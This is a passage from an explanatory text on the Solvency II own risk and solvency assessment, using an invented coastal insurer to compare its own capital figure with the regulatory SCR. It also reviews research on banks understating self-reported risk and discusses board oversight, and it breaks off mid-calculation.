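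The insurer raises underwriting risk from 80 to 95 because it has so many customers on the same coast. This adjustment is hard to estimate from the available data. The insurer's own storm records cover a short period, while a longer record from a wider area includes houses it doesn't insure. Neither is a safe guide when the climate is changing. From 2027, firms with internal models must have procedures to avoid relying too heavily on past data when accounting for climate trends, and the European Commission suggests climate scenarios as one way to do this. Firms without internal models face the same problem with past data.

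For operational risk, the insurer uses 18 instead of the formula's 10. The formula calculates this charge from the volume of premiums and technical provisions, so two insurers of the same size can get the same result even if one has an up-to-date claims system and the other has one that no current employee can repair. The firm's own estimate is also unreliable. Clarke and colleagues report that many Irish insurers represent an operational disaster as a combination of a large expense, lower sales and more customers leaving. The consultants think this isn't very meaningful, though it may reassure a firm that it could survive such a shock. They consider it naive to extrapolate from past losses when cyber threats keep changing. They prefer exercises in which staff act out an incident to find gaps in the controls, but these don't produce a capital figure.

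Finally, the insurer raises the correlation between market and underwriting risk from 0.25 to 0.4, because inflation may well cause losses of both kinds at the same time. It makes repairs more expensive and pushes up interest rates, which reduces the value of bonds. EIOPA lets firms choose correlations that suit their business. However, there are few extreme years from which to estimate them, and a firm that wanted a lower total could find a plausible argument for a lower correlation.

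### Valuation basis, confidence level and horizon

Capital is the difference between assets and liabilities, so the result depends on how the insurer values both. Guideline 9 allows the insurer to use a valuation basis other than Solvency II's when assessing its own capital needs. The insurer must then explain why that basis better reflects its risks, limits and strategy, and estimate how much the change affects the whole balance sheet.

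An insurer that intends to hold its bonds until they mature could argue that a temporary fall in their price does it no harm, and that it should value them at what they will eventually pay. That is reasonable for a life insurer with predictable pensions to pay out over 30 years, but it would be dangerous for the insurer on the coast, which might have to sell bonds at the market price after a storm. The method also goes wrong if a firm values its assets and liabilities on different bases, choosing the more flattering one for each, which is presumably why EIOPA wants a single consistent basis throughout the assessment. EIOPA also rejects saving effort as a reason to depart from Solvency II. The invented insurer keeps the Solvency II values, so its own funds are 180 in both calculations.

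The confidence level sets how bad a year the insurer intends to survive. Keeping the regulator's 99.5% makes the insurer's own capital figure easier to compare with the regulatory requirement. An insurer may want a higher level, and EIOPA mentions some that hold more own funds to support their credit rating. But nobody has observed enough years to tell a one-in-200 loss from a one-in-1,000 loss with any accuracy. The insurer has to record its reason for whichever level it chooses.

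A one-year horizon is practical because there is more data on annual losses than on losses over five years, and an insurer can usually change its prices or reinsurance within the year. But one year is too short for risks that build up slowly, such as court awards that keep rising while old injury claims remain unsettled. The chance of failure also grows over several years. If an insurer began every year with just enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving it, and the years were independent, its chance of surviving ten years would be 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. Article 262 therefore requires insurers to consider the periods relevant to their long-term risks. The invented insurer calculates its capital need for one year at 99.5%, then repeats the calculation for each year of its business plan.

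### The insurer's own figure

With the new inputs, and with counterparty risk and the other two correlations unchanged, the calculation is:

| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 72² + 95² + 15² | 14,434 |
| Market with underwriting | 2 × 0.4 × 72 × 95 | 5,472 |
| Market with counterparty | 2 × 0.25 × 72 × 15 | 540 |
| Underwriting with counterparty | 2 × 0.5 × 95 × 15 | 1,425 |
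| Sum | | 21,871 |
| Square root of the sum | √21,871 | 147.9 |

Operational risk of 18 brings the total to 165.9. Own funds of 180 are 108% of that, compared with 139% of the SCR. The insurer still has more than it thinks it needs, but the margin is 14 rather than the 50 under the formula. Calculating the larger amount does not oblige the insurer to hold it, and its board decides whether the margin is wide enough.

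To find out which judgement matters most, the insurer can go back to the standard formula and make one change at a time.

| Change | Total | Increase over 129.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting from 80 to 95 | 142.6 | 13.1 |
| Market from 60 to 72 | 138.2 | 8.7 |
| Operational from 10 to 18 | 137.5 | 8.0 |
| Market–underwriting correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 | 135.4 | 5.9 |
| All four | 165.9 | 36.4 |

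Underwriting has the largest effect. The separate increases add up to 35.7, and the remaining 0.7 comes from the changes reinforcing one another. The board should therefore spend more time on the storm estimate than on the correlation, which is harder to explain and may well take up more of the meeting. Operational risk also deserves more attention than its size suggests. Each extra million of operational risk adds a full million to the total, whereas diversification reduces the effect of the other amounts, so an extra 12 of market risk adds only 8.7. The insurer also has the weakest evidence for its operational risk amount.

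The confidence level, which the insurer did not change, could have a larger effect than all of these. If losses followed a bell curve, moving from 99.5% to 99.9% would multiply the capital need by about 1.2, to 199, and own funds would cover only 90% of it. An insurer that used the higher level because it wanted a strong credit rating could therefore conclude that it was short of capital, even though its risks were the same.

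None of these inputs is accurate to the nearest million, and EIOPA lets the insurer state its need as a range. If the true underwriting figure lay between 88 and 102, the total would lie between 160 and 172, and the ratio would fall from 113% to 105% across that range. The insurer can also work backwards to find that its margin would disappear if underwriting risk were 111 instead of 95, or if the correlation with market risk were 0.72 instead of 0.4. Directors without statistical training can form a view on whether the storm estimate might be 17% too low.

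### Stresses and scenarios

Stress tests and scenarios describe events that could cause losses, whereas the square-root calculation only gives a total. A stress test in the narrow sense changes one thing, such as share prices, and shows how sensitive the firm is to it. A scenario changes several things at once, which is closer to how crises happen. Clarke and colleagues report that many Irish insurers now study about three to five combined scenarios in depth each year, and that many of the larger ones have cut back on single stresses because they already understand those risks well.

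Suppose the invented insurer tests a stormy year with high inflation. The storms cost it 25 after reinsurance, inflation adds 8 to the cost of existing claims, and its bonds lose 12. Own funds fall by 45, to 135. This is mild compared with the insurer's own calculation, although it would look severe in a board paper. If the insurer's one-in-200 loss is really 165.9, and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, it should expect to lose 45 or more about one year in four. The true frequency is probably lower, since expected profits would absorb part of the loss and insurers' losses tend to be moderate in most years and very large in a few. Even so, the board can't learn much about a one-in-200 year from this scenario.

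Scenarios can be unintentionally mild because the people who write them remember recent years best, and reusing last year's set avoids debate about new ones. Clarke and colleagues criticise insurers that run the same scenarios every year. They write that before 2020, most insurers' pandemic scenarios left out practical effects such as lost sales and staff working from home. Most firms have since rewritten these scenarios to match what happened between 2020 and 2022, although the next pandemic may be quite different.

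A reverse stress test avoids part of this problem because it starts from the bad outcome. The invented insurer would fall to its SCR if it lost 50.5, assuming the SCR itself did not change. Its staff then have to find plausible ways to lose that much, and they might find one they had never put in a scenario, such as a reinsurer failing in the same month as the storm that made the insurer need it. Most Irish insurers look only at solvency in these tests. The consultants suggest also asking what would severely damage profits or sales, which could be the more useful question for a firm that gets a third of its new customers from one broker.

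### Projecting over the business plan

EIOPA expects an insurer to project its capital needs at least as far ahead as its business plan runs, taking account of likely changes in its risks and strategy. Suppose the invented insurer plans to grow for three years. Both capital figures rise by 6% a year as it takes on more business, and retained profits add 5 a year to own funds.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
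|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 180 | 185 | 190 | 195 |
| SCR | 129.5 | 137.3 | 145.5 | 154.2 |
| Own view of need | 165.9 | 175.9 | 186.4 | 197.6 |
| Own funds as % of SCR | 139% | 135% | 131% | 126% |
| Own funds as % of own need | 108% | 105% | 102% | 99% |

By the third year the insurer would be short of capital on its own view of risk, even though everything had gone to plan and its regulatory ratio was still comfortable. An assessment covering only the first year would not have shown this shortfall.

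The quality of the own funds matters as well as the amount. If 20 of the 180 were a subordinated loan (one that ranks behind policyholders' claims) due in the second year, own funds would be 170 at that point, or 91% of the need. EIOPA therefore wants insurers to compare when such items expire with how long their obligations to policyholders last.

Projections depend on the business plan, and plans tend to be optimistic about sales and costs. Clarke and colleagues recall that firms generally took the plan as given when Solvency II began. The better firms now challenge it early in the ORSA. The consultants think this change probably came from an Irish rule that requires the head of the actuarial function to give an opinion on whether the ORSA's projections are appropriate.

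Insurers could also compare their old projections with what happened. The Central Bank of Ireland found in a 2021 review that few firms reflected on how reliable their past projections had been, and then checked a sample of those projections against the results. According to Clarke and colleagues, the firms had tended to overestimate their future SCR and underestimate their future own funds. The central bank thought they might have expected too much new business and too little profit on it. Errors in that direction are safer for policyholders than the reverse, but a board that expects capital to be tighter than it will be may turn down business the insurer has enough capital to support. The check covered only the base case, in which the plan goes as expected, so it doesn't show whether the firms' stressed projections were severe enough.

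### Whether the planned actions would work

An insurer that was losing capital would respond, perhaps by cancelling its dividend, raising money, buying more reinsurance, selling risky investments or turning away new customers. EIOPA lets insurers count such actions in the assessment, and ignoring them would be unrealistic. But they are an easy way to make a bad result look acceptable, and the FSA was complaining as early as 2005 that firms relied on them too heavily. EIOPA asks what each action would achieve financially, what would have to be true for it to work, and how the firm would carry it out during a crisis.

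In the stormy year described above, the invented insurer's own funds fall to 135. If its risks stay the same, that is 31 less than the 165.9 it thinks it needs. It plans to cancel a dividend of 10, which it has already deducted from own funds, and to borrow 25 by issuing subordinated debt. Together these would bring own funds to 170 and close the gap. The board can cancel the dividend alone, but the insurer needs willing investors to issue the debt. EIOPA says an insurer should check its access to the market, the state of that market, its dependence on a particular group of investors, and whether other insurers would be trying to raise money at the same time, as they would be after a great storm. Without the debt, own funds would reach only 145, which is 112% of the SCR but 21 short of the insurer's own figure.

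An insurer could arrange the money in advance through a contract that obliges an investor to buy new shares or debt at a fixed price if a specified disaster happens. Under the European Commission's amendments, such contracts never count as an effective transfer of risk and never reduce the SCR. This makes sense because the investor supplies capital after the loss but does not take over the loss. The insurer could still list the contract as a source of funds in its own assessment if it had good reason to think the investor would be able to pay after the same disaster.

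Controls need the same test as financial actions. EIOPA tells insurers that rely on systems and controls to reduce a risk to consider how well these would work under stress. For example, the invented insurer may have a rule that two people must approve every large claim. This prevents fraud and mistakes in an ordinary week, but in the week after a storm, with ten times the usual number of claims and half the staff unable to reach the office, the second person may approve claims without checking them.

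## Why the insurer's own figure may differ from regulatory capital and does not replace it

The coastal insurer has an SCR of €129.5 million and its own capital figure of €165.9 million. For this insurer, the gap shows how badly the standard formula fits, because it kept the regulator's confidence level, one-year horizon and valuation rules and changed only its view of the risks. An insurer that used a different confidence level, horizon or valuation basis could have the same gap for other reasons. Solvency II therefore requires insurers to assess the formula's fit separately, risk by risk. It also keeps the insurer's own figure from becoming a legal requirement.

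### Testing the assumptions behind the SCR

Article 45(1)(c) requires every insurer to assess how significantly its risk profile deviates from the assumptions underlying its SCR. A firm with an approved internal model has to examine that model in the same way. EIOPA wants insurers to understand the assumptions and compare them with what they know about their own business.

Guideline 12 lets the insurer begin with a qualitative analysis. If this indicates that the deviation is not significant, the insurer need not quantify it. For a motor insurer with ordinary customers all over the country, a few pages of reasoning may well be enough. But the insurer then decides whether to quantify the deviation without having calculated anything, and one that would rather not find a deviation can stop there. EIOPA also expects the insurer to rank its risks, examine how the formula's result responds to changes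 in the main parameters and in its reinsurance, and explain why any simplifications are justified. Much of this takes some calculation, which makes it somewhat harder to stop at the qualitative analysis.

The comparison covers the formula's individual stresses, the correlations between them and the risks that the formula leaves out. The coastal insurer's might look like this:

| Part of the formula | What the formula does | Why it fits this insurer badly |
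|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | Applies no spread shock to EU governments' debt in their own currency | It holds 150 of one government's bonds |
| Windstorm | Gives all insured property in a zone the same weight | Its houses are closer to the sea than most in the zone |
| Operational risk | Bases the charge on the volume of business | Volume is a poor guide to the state of its claims system |
| Correlation of market and underwriting risk | Fixes it at 0.25 | Inflation could cause both losses together |
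| Loss of the main broker | Leaves it out | The broker brings in a third of new customers |

The insurer must then decide whether the deviations are significant. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 11/008* (2012) leaves this to the firm's judgement but says the final test is how much the SCR would change if the calculation took the deviation into account. Each of the coastal insurer's four adjustments would raise the SCR by only 5 to 10% on its own, but together they would raise it by 28%, not counting the broker. An insurer that judged each deviation separately could therefore call them all minor and miss the large total.

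### What the insurer can do about a deviation

An insurer that finds a significant deviation is expected to consider how to address it, and EIOPA suggests several ways. One is to replace some of the formula's underwriting parameters, if the supervisor approves, with ones calculated from the insurer's own data. This would help the insurer of lorry fleets, whose claims are more volatile than the formula allows for. It would do little for the coastal insurer, because the replaceable parameters mainly concern the volatility of premiums and claims reserves. They don't include the windstorm weights, the treatment of government bonds or the correlation between market and underwriting risk.

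The coastal insurer could instead develop an internal model, perhaps a partial one that covers only storms. This would deal with its largest deviation, but the insurer would have to meet the supervisor's conditions for approval and keep meeting them, which is expensive for a medium-sized firm.

It could also change its business to fit the formula better, for example by selling more policies inland, or take less risk. Suppose it bought enough reinsurance to cut its own estimate of underwriting risk from 95 to 80. Its own capital need would fall from 165.9 to 152.7, before allowing for the price of the reinsurance and the chance that the reinsurer fails to pay. The SCR would fall too, because the formula also gives credit for reinsurance. The reinsurance would make the insurer safer, but the formula would still be a poor fit for its business.

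An insurer is free to hold more own funds and change nothing else, which would better protect its policyholders, but EIOPA's suggestions don't include this option. The SCR is also the level at which the supervisor can step in, so if it is too low, the supervisor will step in too late.

### Why comparing the totals does not work

EIOPA considers it unlikely that an insurer can find the deviation simply by subtracting the SCR from its own figure, because the two figures can rest on different bases and include different items.

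Imagine an inland insurer whose risks match the formula's assumptions exactly and whose SCR is also 129.5. It wants a strong credit rating, so it measures its own capital need at a confidence level of 99.95%, a loss expected in one year out of 2,000. If losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, the 99.5% loss is 2.58 standard deviations from the centre and the 99.95% loss is 3.29. The inland insurer's own figure is therefore

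129.5 × 3.29 / 2.58 ≈ 165,

which is almost the same as the coastal insurer's 165.9. Yet the inland insurer agrees with the formula about every one of its risks. Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that the formula was equally wrong for both firms.

The time horizon can have an even larger effect. If the inland insurer kept the 99.5% level but looked three years ahead, and losses were independent from year to year, its figure would be 129.5 × √3, or about 224, before counting any profits. Planned actions can lower the figure. An insurer that has agreed to sell shares as soon as markets fall may count the smaller loss in its ORSA.

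Equal totals can be just as misleading. Suppose the formula puts an insurer's underwriting risk at 80 when it is really 95, and its market risk at 60 when it is really 38.5. With the formula's correlations and other inputs unchanged, the corrected figures give the same total of 129.5. The insurer would see no gap, although the formula was wrong about its two largest risks. If it later moved its cautious investments into shares, the formula would no longer overstate its market risk, so nothing would offset the understated storm risk.

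For these reasons EIOPA describes the exercise as a comparison of risk profiles and not of numbers. The significance of a deviation is still judged by its effect on the SCR, which is recalculated at 99.5% over one year with the deviation included. This test does not use the insurer's overall solvency needs.

### Why the own figure sets no requirement

Under Article 45(7), the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". Supervisors can adjust the SCR only under the directive's articles on capital add-ons and groups. If the coastal insurer's own funds fell from 180 to 150, it would have 16 less than it thinks it needs, but it would still meet the capital requirement, with 116% of its SCR. The rule also applies when an insurer's own figure is lower than its SCR, so a firm with an SCR of 129.5 must hold that amount even if it thinks it needs only 110.

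The main argument for letting an insurer hold less capital than it estimates it needs is that it would have an incentive to underestimate if its own figure set the requirement. Every million it took off the estimate would free a million of own funds for dividends or new business. The benefit would be immediate, while any penalty would come later, and only if somebody could show that the estimate had been too low. Staff could lower the figure without lying. The coastal insurer's staff chose a two-point rise in bond yields and a correlation of 0.4, but they could have defended one and a half points and 0.3 without much trouble. The pressure would be greatest on firms that were short of capital, whose policyholders most need an accurate figure.

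### What happened when banks reported their own risk

Banking offers a test of this argument, because banks' own risk estimates have helped set their capital requirements for years. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in Germany in 2007, a bank with approved models estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and it must hold more capital against a loan when the estimate is higher. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach, out of 1,603 in their data. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital for some of its loans but not for others. The bank reported estimates for both groups.

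The researchers looked for firms that were borrowing from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Both banks were estimating the same thing, the firm's chance of default. The estimates that counted towards capital were 22 to 29% lower. The averages for all the loans, from 2008 to 2012, point the same way:

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
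|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Supervisors had approved all of the banks' models, yet the banks reported less risk on the loans that defaulted more often. If the rules had used actual default rates, the capital required against the unsecured part of these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

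The bias may not have been deliberate, though the capital requirement was too low either way. The banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new approach, and the underestimates came mainly from loans made after the reform. A firm tends to borrow from whichever bank has the most optimistic view of it, so the banks may have won the loans they had misjudged. Behn and colleagues accept this possibility, but they point out that the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

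The other group of loans, where the estimates had no effect on capital, is the most relevant to Article 45(7). The same banks' estimates for these loans matched the actual default rate in 2008 and were slightly too high in the following years. This suggests that removing the link to capital makes self-reported figures more accurate. The comparison with the ORSA is imperfect, however, because the banks still needed supervisors to approve the models for these loans. That gave them a reason to get the estimates right that an insurer doesn't have for its overall solvency needs.

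Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used daily trading results instead of defaults to study 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and its capital requirement rises with that figure. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, so its losses should not exceed that figure more often. Accurate reporting would have produced about 0.63 such breaches per quarter. The average was 0.54, close to that rate, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

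The crisis surprised everybody, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. To test whether the banks that lost capital simply had bad models, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank that has just reached five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This is good evidence that incentives affected the number of breaches, as long as banks with five breaches don't have much worse models than banks with four, which is likely but not certain.

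In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared estimates of the borrower's chance of default from 15 banks that held shares in the same large loans, using 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between weakly and strongly capitalised banks was as large as one percentage point. The difference was smaller for borrowers listed on the stock market, where banks have less room for judgement.

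Plosser and Santos measured the banks only against one another, so their study can't show whose estimates were right. The pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that the weaker banks weren't just less cautious by temperament. The weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that they left out information they used to set those rates. However, some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period in which the estimates did not yet affect their capital, so the bias at those banks can only have come from the expectation that the estimates soon would.

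The German and American results also differ on where the bias is greatest. Among the safest quarter of the German loans, the actual default rate was about nine times the estimate, compared with only 1.2 times among the riskiest quarter. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the later version of the American study, reports that low capital has a stronger effect for risky loans. Both studies explain their results by the shape of the same capital formula, in which a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe loan, but a larger cut is needed to save the same amount on a risky one. Because this explanation fits both patterns, neither tests it very severely. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since a nine-fold error on a tiny probability is small in percentage points. All three studies nevertheless found that banks with less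 capital reported lower risk.

### How far the bank evidence applies to insurers

Supervisors would find it harder to catch an understated figure at an insurer than at a bank. A trading desk produces a result every day, so a misleading figure can show up within months. Suppose the coastal insurer needs 165.9 but reports 129.5. If its losses are normally distributed, they would exceed the reported figure about once in 45 years instead of once in 200. The insurer would have an 80% chance of going ten years without such a loss, compared with 95% if it had reported 165.9. Supervisors could therefore learn very little from ten years of results about whether the figure was honest, and by the time a loss exposed it, the own funds might be gone.

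When British insurers' self-assessments fed into their capital under the ICAS regime, the FSA's figures came out about 14% above the industry's, which is consistent with understatement but doesn't prove it. Article 45(7) doesn't entirely remove insurers' incentive to understate, because a firm that uses an internal model for its SCR is in much the same position as the German banks. The supervisor's approval and the formal use test are meant to prevent such a firm from understating, but approval alone did not prevent it in Germany.

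Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) argue that the banking evidence favours simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which limits borrowing without relying on the bank's view of risk. Solvency II partly follows this approach for firms on the standard formula, because the supervisor enforces a figure that the firm can do little to influence, and the firm's own judgement goes into a separate figure. But a figure that has no effect on capital can be prepared carelessly, since nobody loses money if it is wrong.

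### What candour can still cost

The supervisor can still respond to an assessment with a capital add-on, an increase in the SCR that Article 37 permits in exceptional circumstances. One ground for an add-on is that the firm's risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions behind its SCR, and Article 45(1)(c) requires the firm to assess this deviation. An honest assessment therefore gives the supervisor evidence for raising the requirement. If the supervisor accepted the coastal insurer's whole analysis, it could justify an add-on of up to 36.4. The SCR would become 165.9, and the insurer's ratio would drop from 139% to 108% without any change in its business. The supervisor could also informally discourage the insurer from paying a dividend that year. A finance director who expects either response has a reason to keep the deviation small, despite Article 45(7).

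The law restricts the use of add-ons. The supervisor must give reasons for the decision and review it at least once a year. When a firm uses the standard formula, the supervisor can impose an add-on for a deviation only if requiring an internal model would be inappropriate or has not worked, or while the firm is developing one. The size of the add-on must reflect the 99.5% standard, so the supervisor could not use the inland insurer's 165 as a ground, because the firm chose that figure to get a better credit rating. The firm can also act first, by buying reinsurance or applying to use its own parameters.

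A firm also takes a risk if it conceals a deviation, because supervisors receive detailed data on its investments and policies and may notice the houses on the seafront themselves. Supervisors can separately impose a capital add-on for serious governance weaknesses that prevent a firm from properly identifying and managing its risks, if other measures are unlikely to correct them in time. A firm that failed to report an obvious deviation could therefore face a higher capital requirement and lose its supervisor's trust.

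These replies show that a firm risks less by being candid than it would if the figure set the requirement directly, but not that it risks nothing. A firm can report high overall solvency needs quite safely if it attributes them to a cautious confidence level. It takes more of a risk by reporting that the formula understates its storm losses. The coastal insurer could therefore attribute its 165.9 to a cautious confidence level, like the inland insurer's, and use the qualitative first step to declare its deviations insignificant. It would report its total honestly, but its board and its supervisor would not learn that the problem was storms.

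Outside researchers can't easily check whether insurers do this, because ORSA reports are confidential. Supervisors have the reports and could compare insurers just above their SCR with well-capitalised insurers that have similar business. If the first group reports smaller deviations, it is probably responding to the same incentive as the banks.

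## How a board takes charge of the assessment and uses it in decisions

The coastal insurer's figure of 165.9 (all amounts below are in millions of euros) depends on its staff's judgements about storms, bond yields and a claims system. The directors answer for those judgements. Under Article 40 of Solvency II, the board has ultimate responsibility for the insurer's compliance, which includes carrying out the ORSA and using it.

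### Steering the work and challenging the results

Under Guideline 2 of EIOPA's ORSA guidelines, the board should take an active part in the assessment, steer how the insurer performs it and challenge the results. The International Actuarial Association describes a more limited role, in which directors oversee management's assessment and challenge the results management brings them. A board that comes in only at that stage can question the storm estimate, but it has no results to discuss for scenarios that management didn't run. It also knows by then which answers would be convenient, and most boards would find good arguments for those. If the coastal insurer's directors picked their confidence level after seeing the figures, they would be choosing between a need of 166, which their own funds cover, and one of 199, which they don't.

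The board can settle some of this in advance through the ORSA policy, which it must approve. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers, expects the policy to describe the board's responsibilities and how it owns the ORSA. But the policy changes little from year to year, so directors also need to meet before each assessment to choose the scenarios and tell staff which decisions are coming. If the insurer may sell its motor business, for example, staff should test a version of the company without it.

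EIOPA expects the board to challenge which risks the staff identified, how they assessed them, and whether the assumptions behind the SCR are appropriate. Directors don't always need statistics to do this. Suppose the first draft put underwriting risk at 90, and a director who lives on the coast asked whether the storm records covered the houses built along the seafront in the past ten years. They didn't, so the staff raised the figure to 95, and the insurer's own need rose from 161.5 to 165.9.

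The PRA (2016) gives examples of useful evidence of the board's challenge, such as a log of key decisions, the documents used and a list of follow-up actions for named individuals. The ORSA report should also show the board's sign-off, the key conclusions and the actions it agreed, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes supervisory statement SS1916 Solvency II ORSA* (2016). For the storm estimate, a good record would include the director's question and the figure before and after it. Minutes that record only that the board "discussed and challenged" the assessment don't show how much discussion took place.

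The board also tells managers what to do if certain risks occur. The coastal insurer's directors might decide that it will pay no dividend whenever its own funds are below its own need. This rule would apply in the stormy year that leaves it with own funds of 135. Directors can agree on it more easily in a quiet year than when shareholders are already expecting the money. The board also approves the short-term and long-term capital plans. EIOPA wants these to include alternatives, so that the insurer can meet its capital requirements even if conditions are worse than expected.

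### What the board can delegate

People other than the board members do most of the work on the assessment. The risk department usually runs the process, and the finance department supplies the projections. EIOPA requires the actuarial function to give its view on whether the insurer would keep complying with the rules on technical provisions, and to identify the risks that come from uncertainty in calculating those provisions. Consultants can build the model, lead workshops or review the result.

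Clarke and colleagues, who are consultants, point out that internal auditors usually check only whether the ORSA complies with Solvency II, so they won't notice where it could be more useful. The consultants suggest asking the independent non-executive directors, who typically know how other insurers run their ORSAs, or paying for an independent review, a service the consultants' own firm sells.

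The board can't delegate the decision about how much risk to take. An actuary can estimate that storms and other claims might cost 95 in a very bad year, but the board has to decide whether a margin of 14 above the insurer's own need is wide enough. The board also has to approve the results itself, which the American model law doesn't require.

Directors rely on information from the people they are supposed to challenge. Financier Worldwide's *Extracting business value via ORSA* (2017) notes that they need a sound understanding of the main assumptions to challenge well. Long board papers make this harder, and Clarke and colleagues report that these papers, including the ORSA report, have grown significantly since Solvency II began. Some insurers now use slides, move less important material to appendices or spread the assessment over several meetings. In Actuarial Post's *Current regulatory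 issues and PRA expectations*, a speaker strongly encouraged non-executive directors to make sure they receive the ORSA in a format they can engage with and use.

A shorter report gives staff more say over what directors see. If the coastal insurer's summary gave only the ratio of 108%, the board wouldn't know that the storm estimate explains more of the difference from the SCR than any other judgement. To avoid this, directors can ask every year which few assumptions change the result most, and by how much.

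### The duty to use it

The European Union's 2025 directive changes much of Article 45 but not the use test in Article 45(4), which requires insurers to take the ORSA into account in strategic decisions.

Solvency II doesn't define a strategic decision or explain what taking the assessment into account involves. It clearly doesn't oblige the board to follow the results. A board that sees its margin shrinking, discusses it and decides to grow anyway has arguably complied. The law could hardly require more without turning the insurer's own figure into a capital requirement. The use test therefore applies only to how the board reaches its decision.

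Guideline 13 names three areas in which the insurer should use both the results of the ORSA and the insights gained along the way. For the coastal insurer they might produce these questions:

| Area | Decision before the board | What the assessment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capital management | Whether to pay a dividend of 10 | Own funds are only 108% of own need |
| Business planning | Whether to grow by 6% a year | Own funds would fall below own need in the third year |
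| Product design | Whether coastal customers should pay the first part of each storm claim | Storms on one stretch of coast are its largest risk |

The list is a minimum, and EIOPA also expects the assessment to help an insurer set premiums and decide which risks to keep or transfer. Its *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021) calls for boards to use the assessment in any strategic discussion, particularly when events could affect the company materially. During the pandemic, these discussions included whether policies stated clearly enough what they covered and excluded. An insurer that found a vague clause in its business interruption policies could reduce its risk by rewriting the clause for new customers, an option it would not have found through any capital calculation.

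EIOPA's explanatory text gives the most practical instruction. An insurer needs to consider any major decision that may materially affect its risks or own funds through the ORSA before it takes the decision. It can work out how the decision would change the results of the last assessment and the regulatory capital requirements, without repeating the whole assessment each time. The words "taken into account" are vague, but a director can check whether the analysis came before the decision, because both have dates. However, explanatory text carries less weight than the guideline it explains, and much less than the directive.

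When EIOPA (2026) consulted on shortening its guidelines, Insurance Europe asked it to keep the rules clear on how the ORSA fits into strategic decisions. According to Hadjistyllis, European actuaries warned more generally that a practice that seems well established may exist only because of a guideline. This is plausible, but nobody can test it without deleting the guideline. Article 45(4) would still apply without the guideline, but on its own it would give a small insurer little idea of what to do.

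### When in the year to do it

Staff need a business plan to project how much capital the insurer will require, but the board can't sensibly approve the plan without that projection. The insurer can solve this by assessing a draft plan, revising it, and then approving both the plan and the assessment.

Suppose the coastal insurer's financial year and its reinsurance contracts both start on 1 January. The table compares two ways of organising the work.

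| Month | Assessment before the final plan | Assessment after the final plan |
|---|---|---|
| May | Board chooses methods and scenarios | |
| June | Managers draft next year's plan | Managers draft next year's plan |
| July–August | Staff calculate own need and test the draft | Managers refine the draft |
| September | Board discusses the results and asks for changes | Board discusses the plan |
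| October | Managers revise the plan and get reinsurance quotes | Managers get quotes for the same reinsurance as last year |
| November | Board approves the plan and the ORSA | Board approves the plan |
| January | New reinsurance starts | Old reinsurance continues for another year |
| February–March | Board checks progress on the agreed actions | Staff run the ORSA on the approved plan, and the board approves it |

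With the later assessment, the board learns in March that own funds are only 108% of the insurer's own need. By then the insurer has renewed its reinsurance, set its prices and given the sales staff their targets. It could still buy more cover or slow its growth mid-year, but managers would have to reopen decisions they have just made, which gives them a strong reason to call 108% adequate. When they draft the next plan in June, the result is three months old and nobody has acted on it, even if the calculations were excellent.

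EIOPA said in 2021 that insurers should time the ORSA so that its results can enter strategic planning. Mariano Selvaggi of the consultancy Bovill told Financier Worldwide that aligning the ORSA with other reporting and planning was a major challenge. One reason may be the reference date, which must generally match the one used for the SCR calculation. An insurer that uses year-end figures will naturally start work in January, after the board has approved the plan. But EIOPA accepts a different date if the risk profile hasn't changed materially between the two dates, so insurers keep to this timetable partly out of habit.

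Most Irish insurers spread the work over three to six months, according to Clarke and colleagues, with separate discussions of the plan, the scenarios and the results. This gives directors several chances to make changes while they are still easy to make.

### The coastal insurer buys reinsurance

At the September meeting, the coastal insurer's directors have the results. They have set a risk tolerance limit that requires own funds of at least 199, which is 120% of the insurer's own need. The insurer has 180, so it is 19 short. The staff present four options.

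| Option | Own need | Own funds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 165.9 | 180 | 108% |
| Replace the government bonds with safer ones, cutting market risk from 72 to 60 | 156.9 | 180 | 115% |
| Buy reinsurance, cutting underwriting risk from 95 to 70 | 147.0 | 180 | 122% |
| Raise 19 of new own funds | 165.9 | 199 | 120% |

Safer bonds would help but wouldn't be enough. The reinsurance would leave the company with a larger claim on its reinsurers after a storm, when they might be in trouble themselves, so the staff also raise counterparty risk from 15 to 20. With the same correlations as before, and 18 for operational risk, the new figure is

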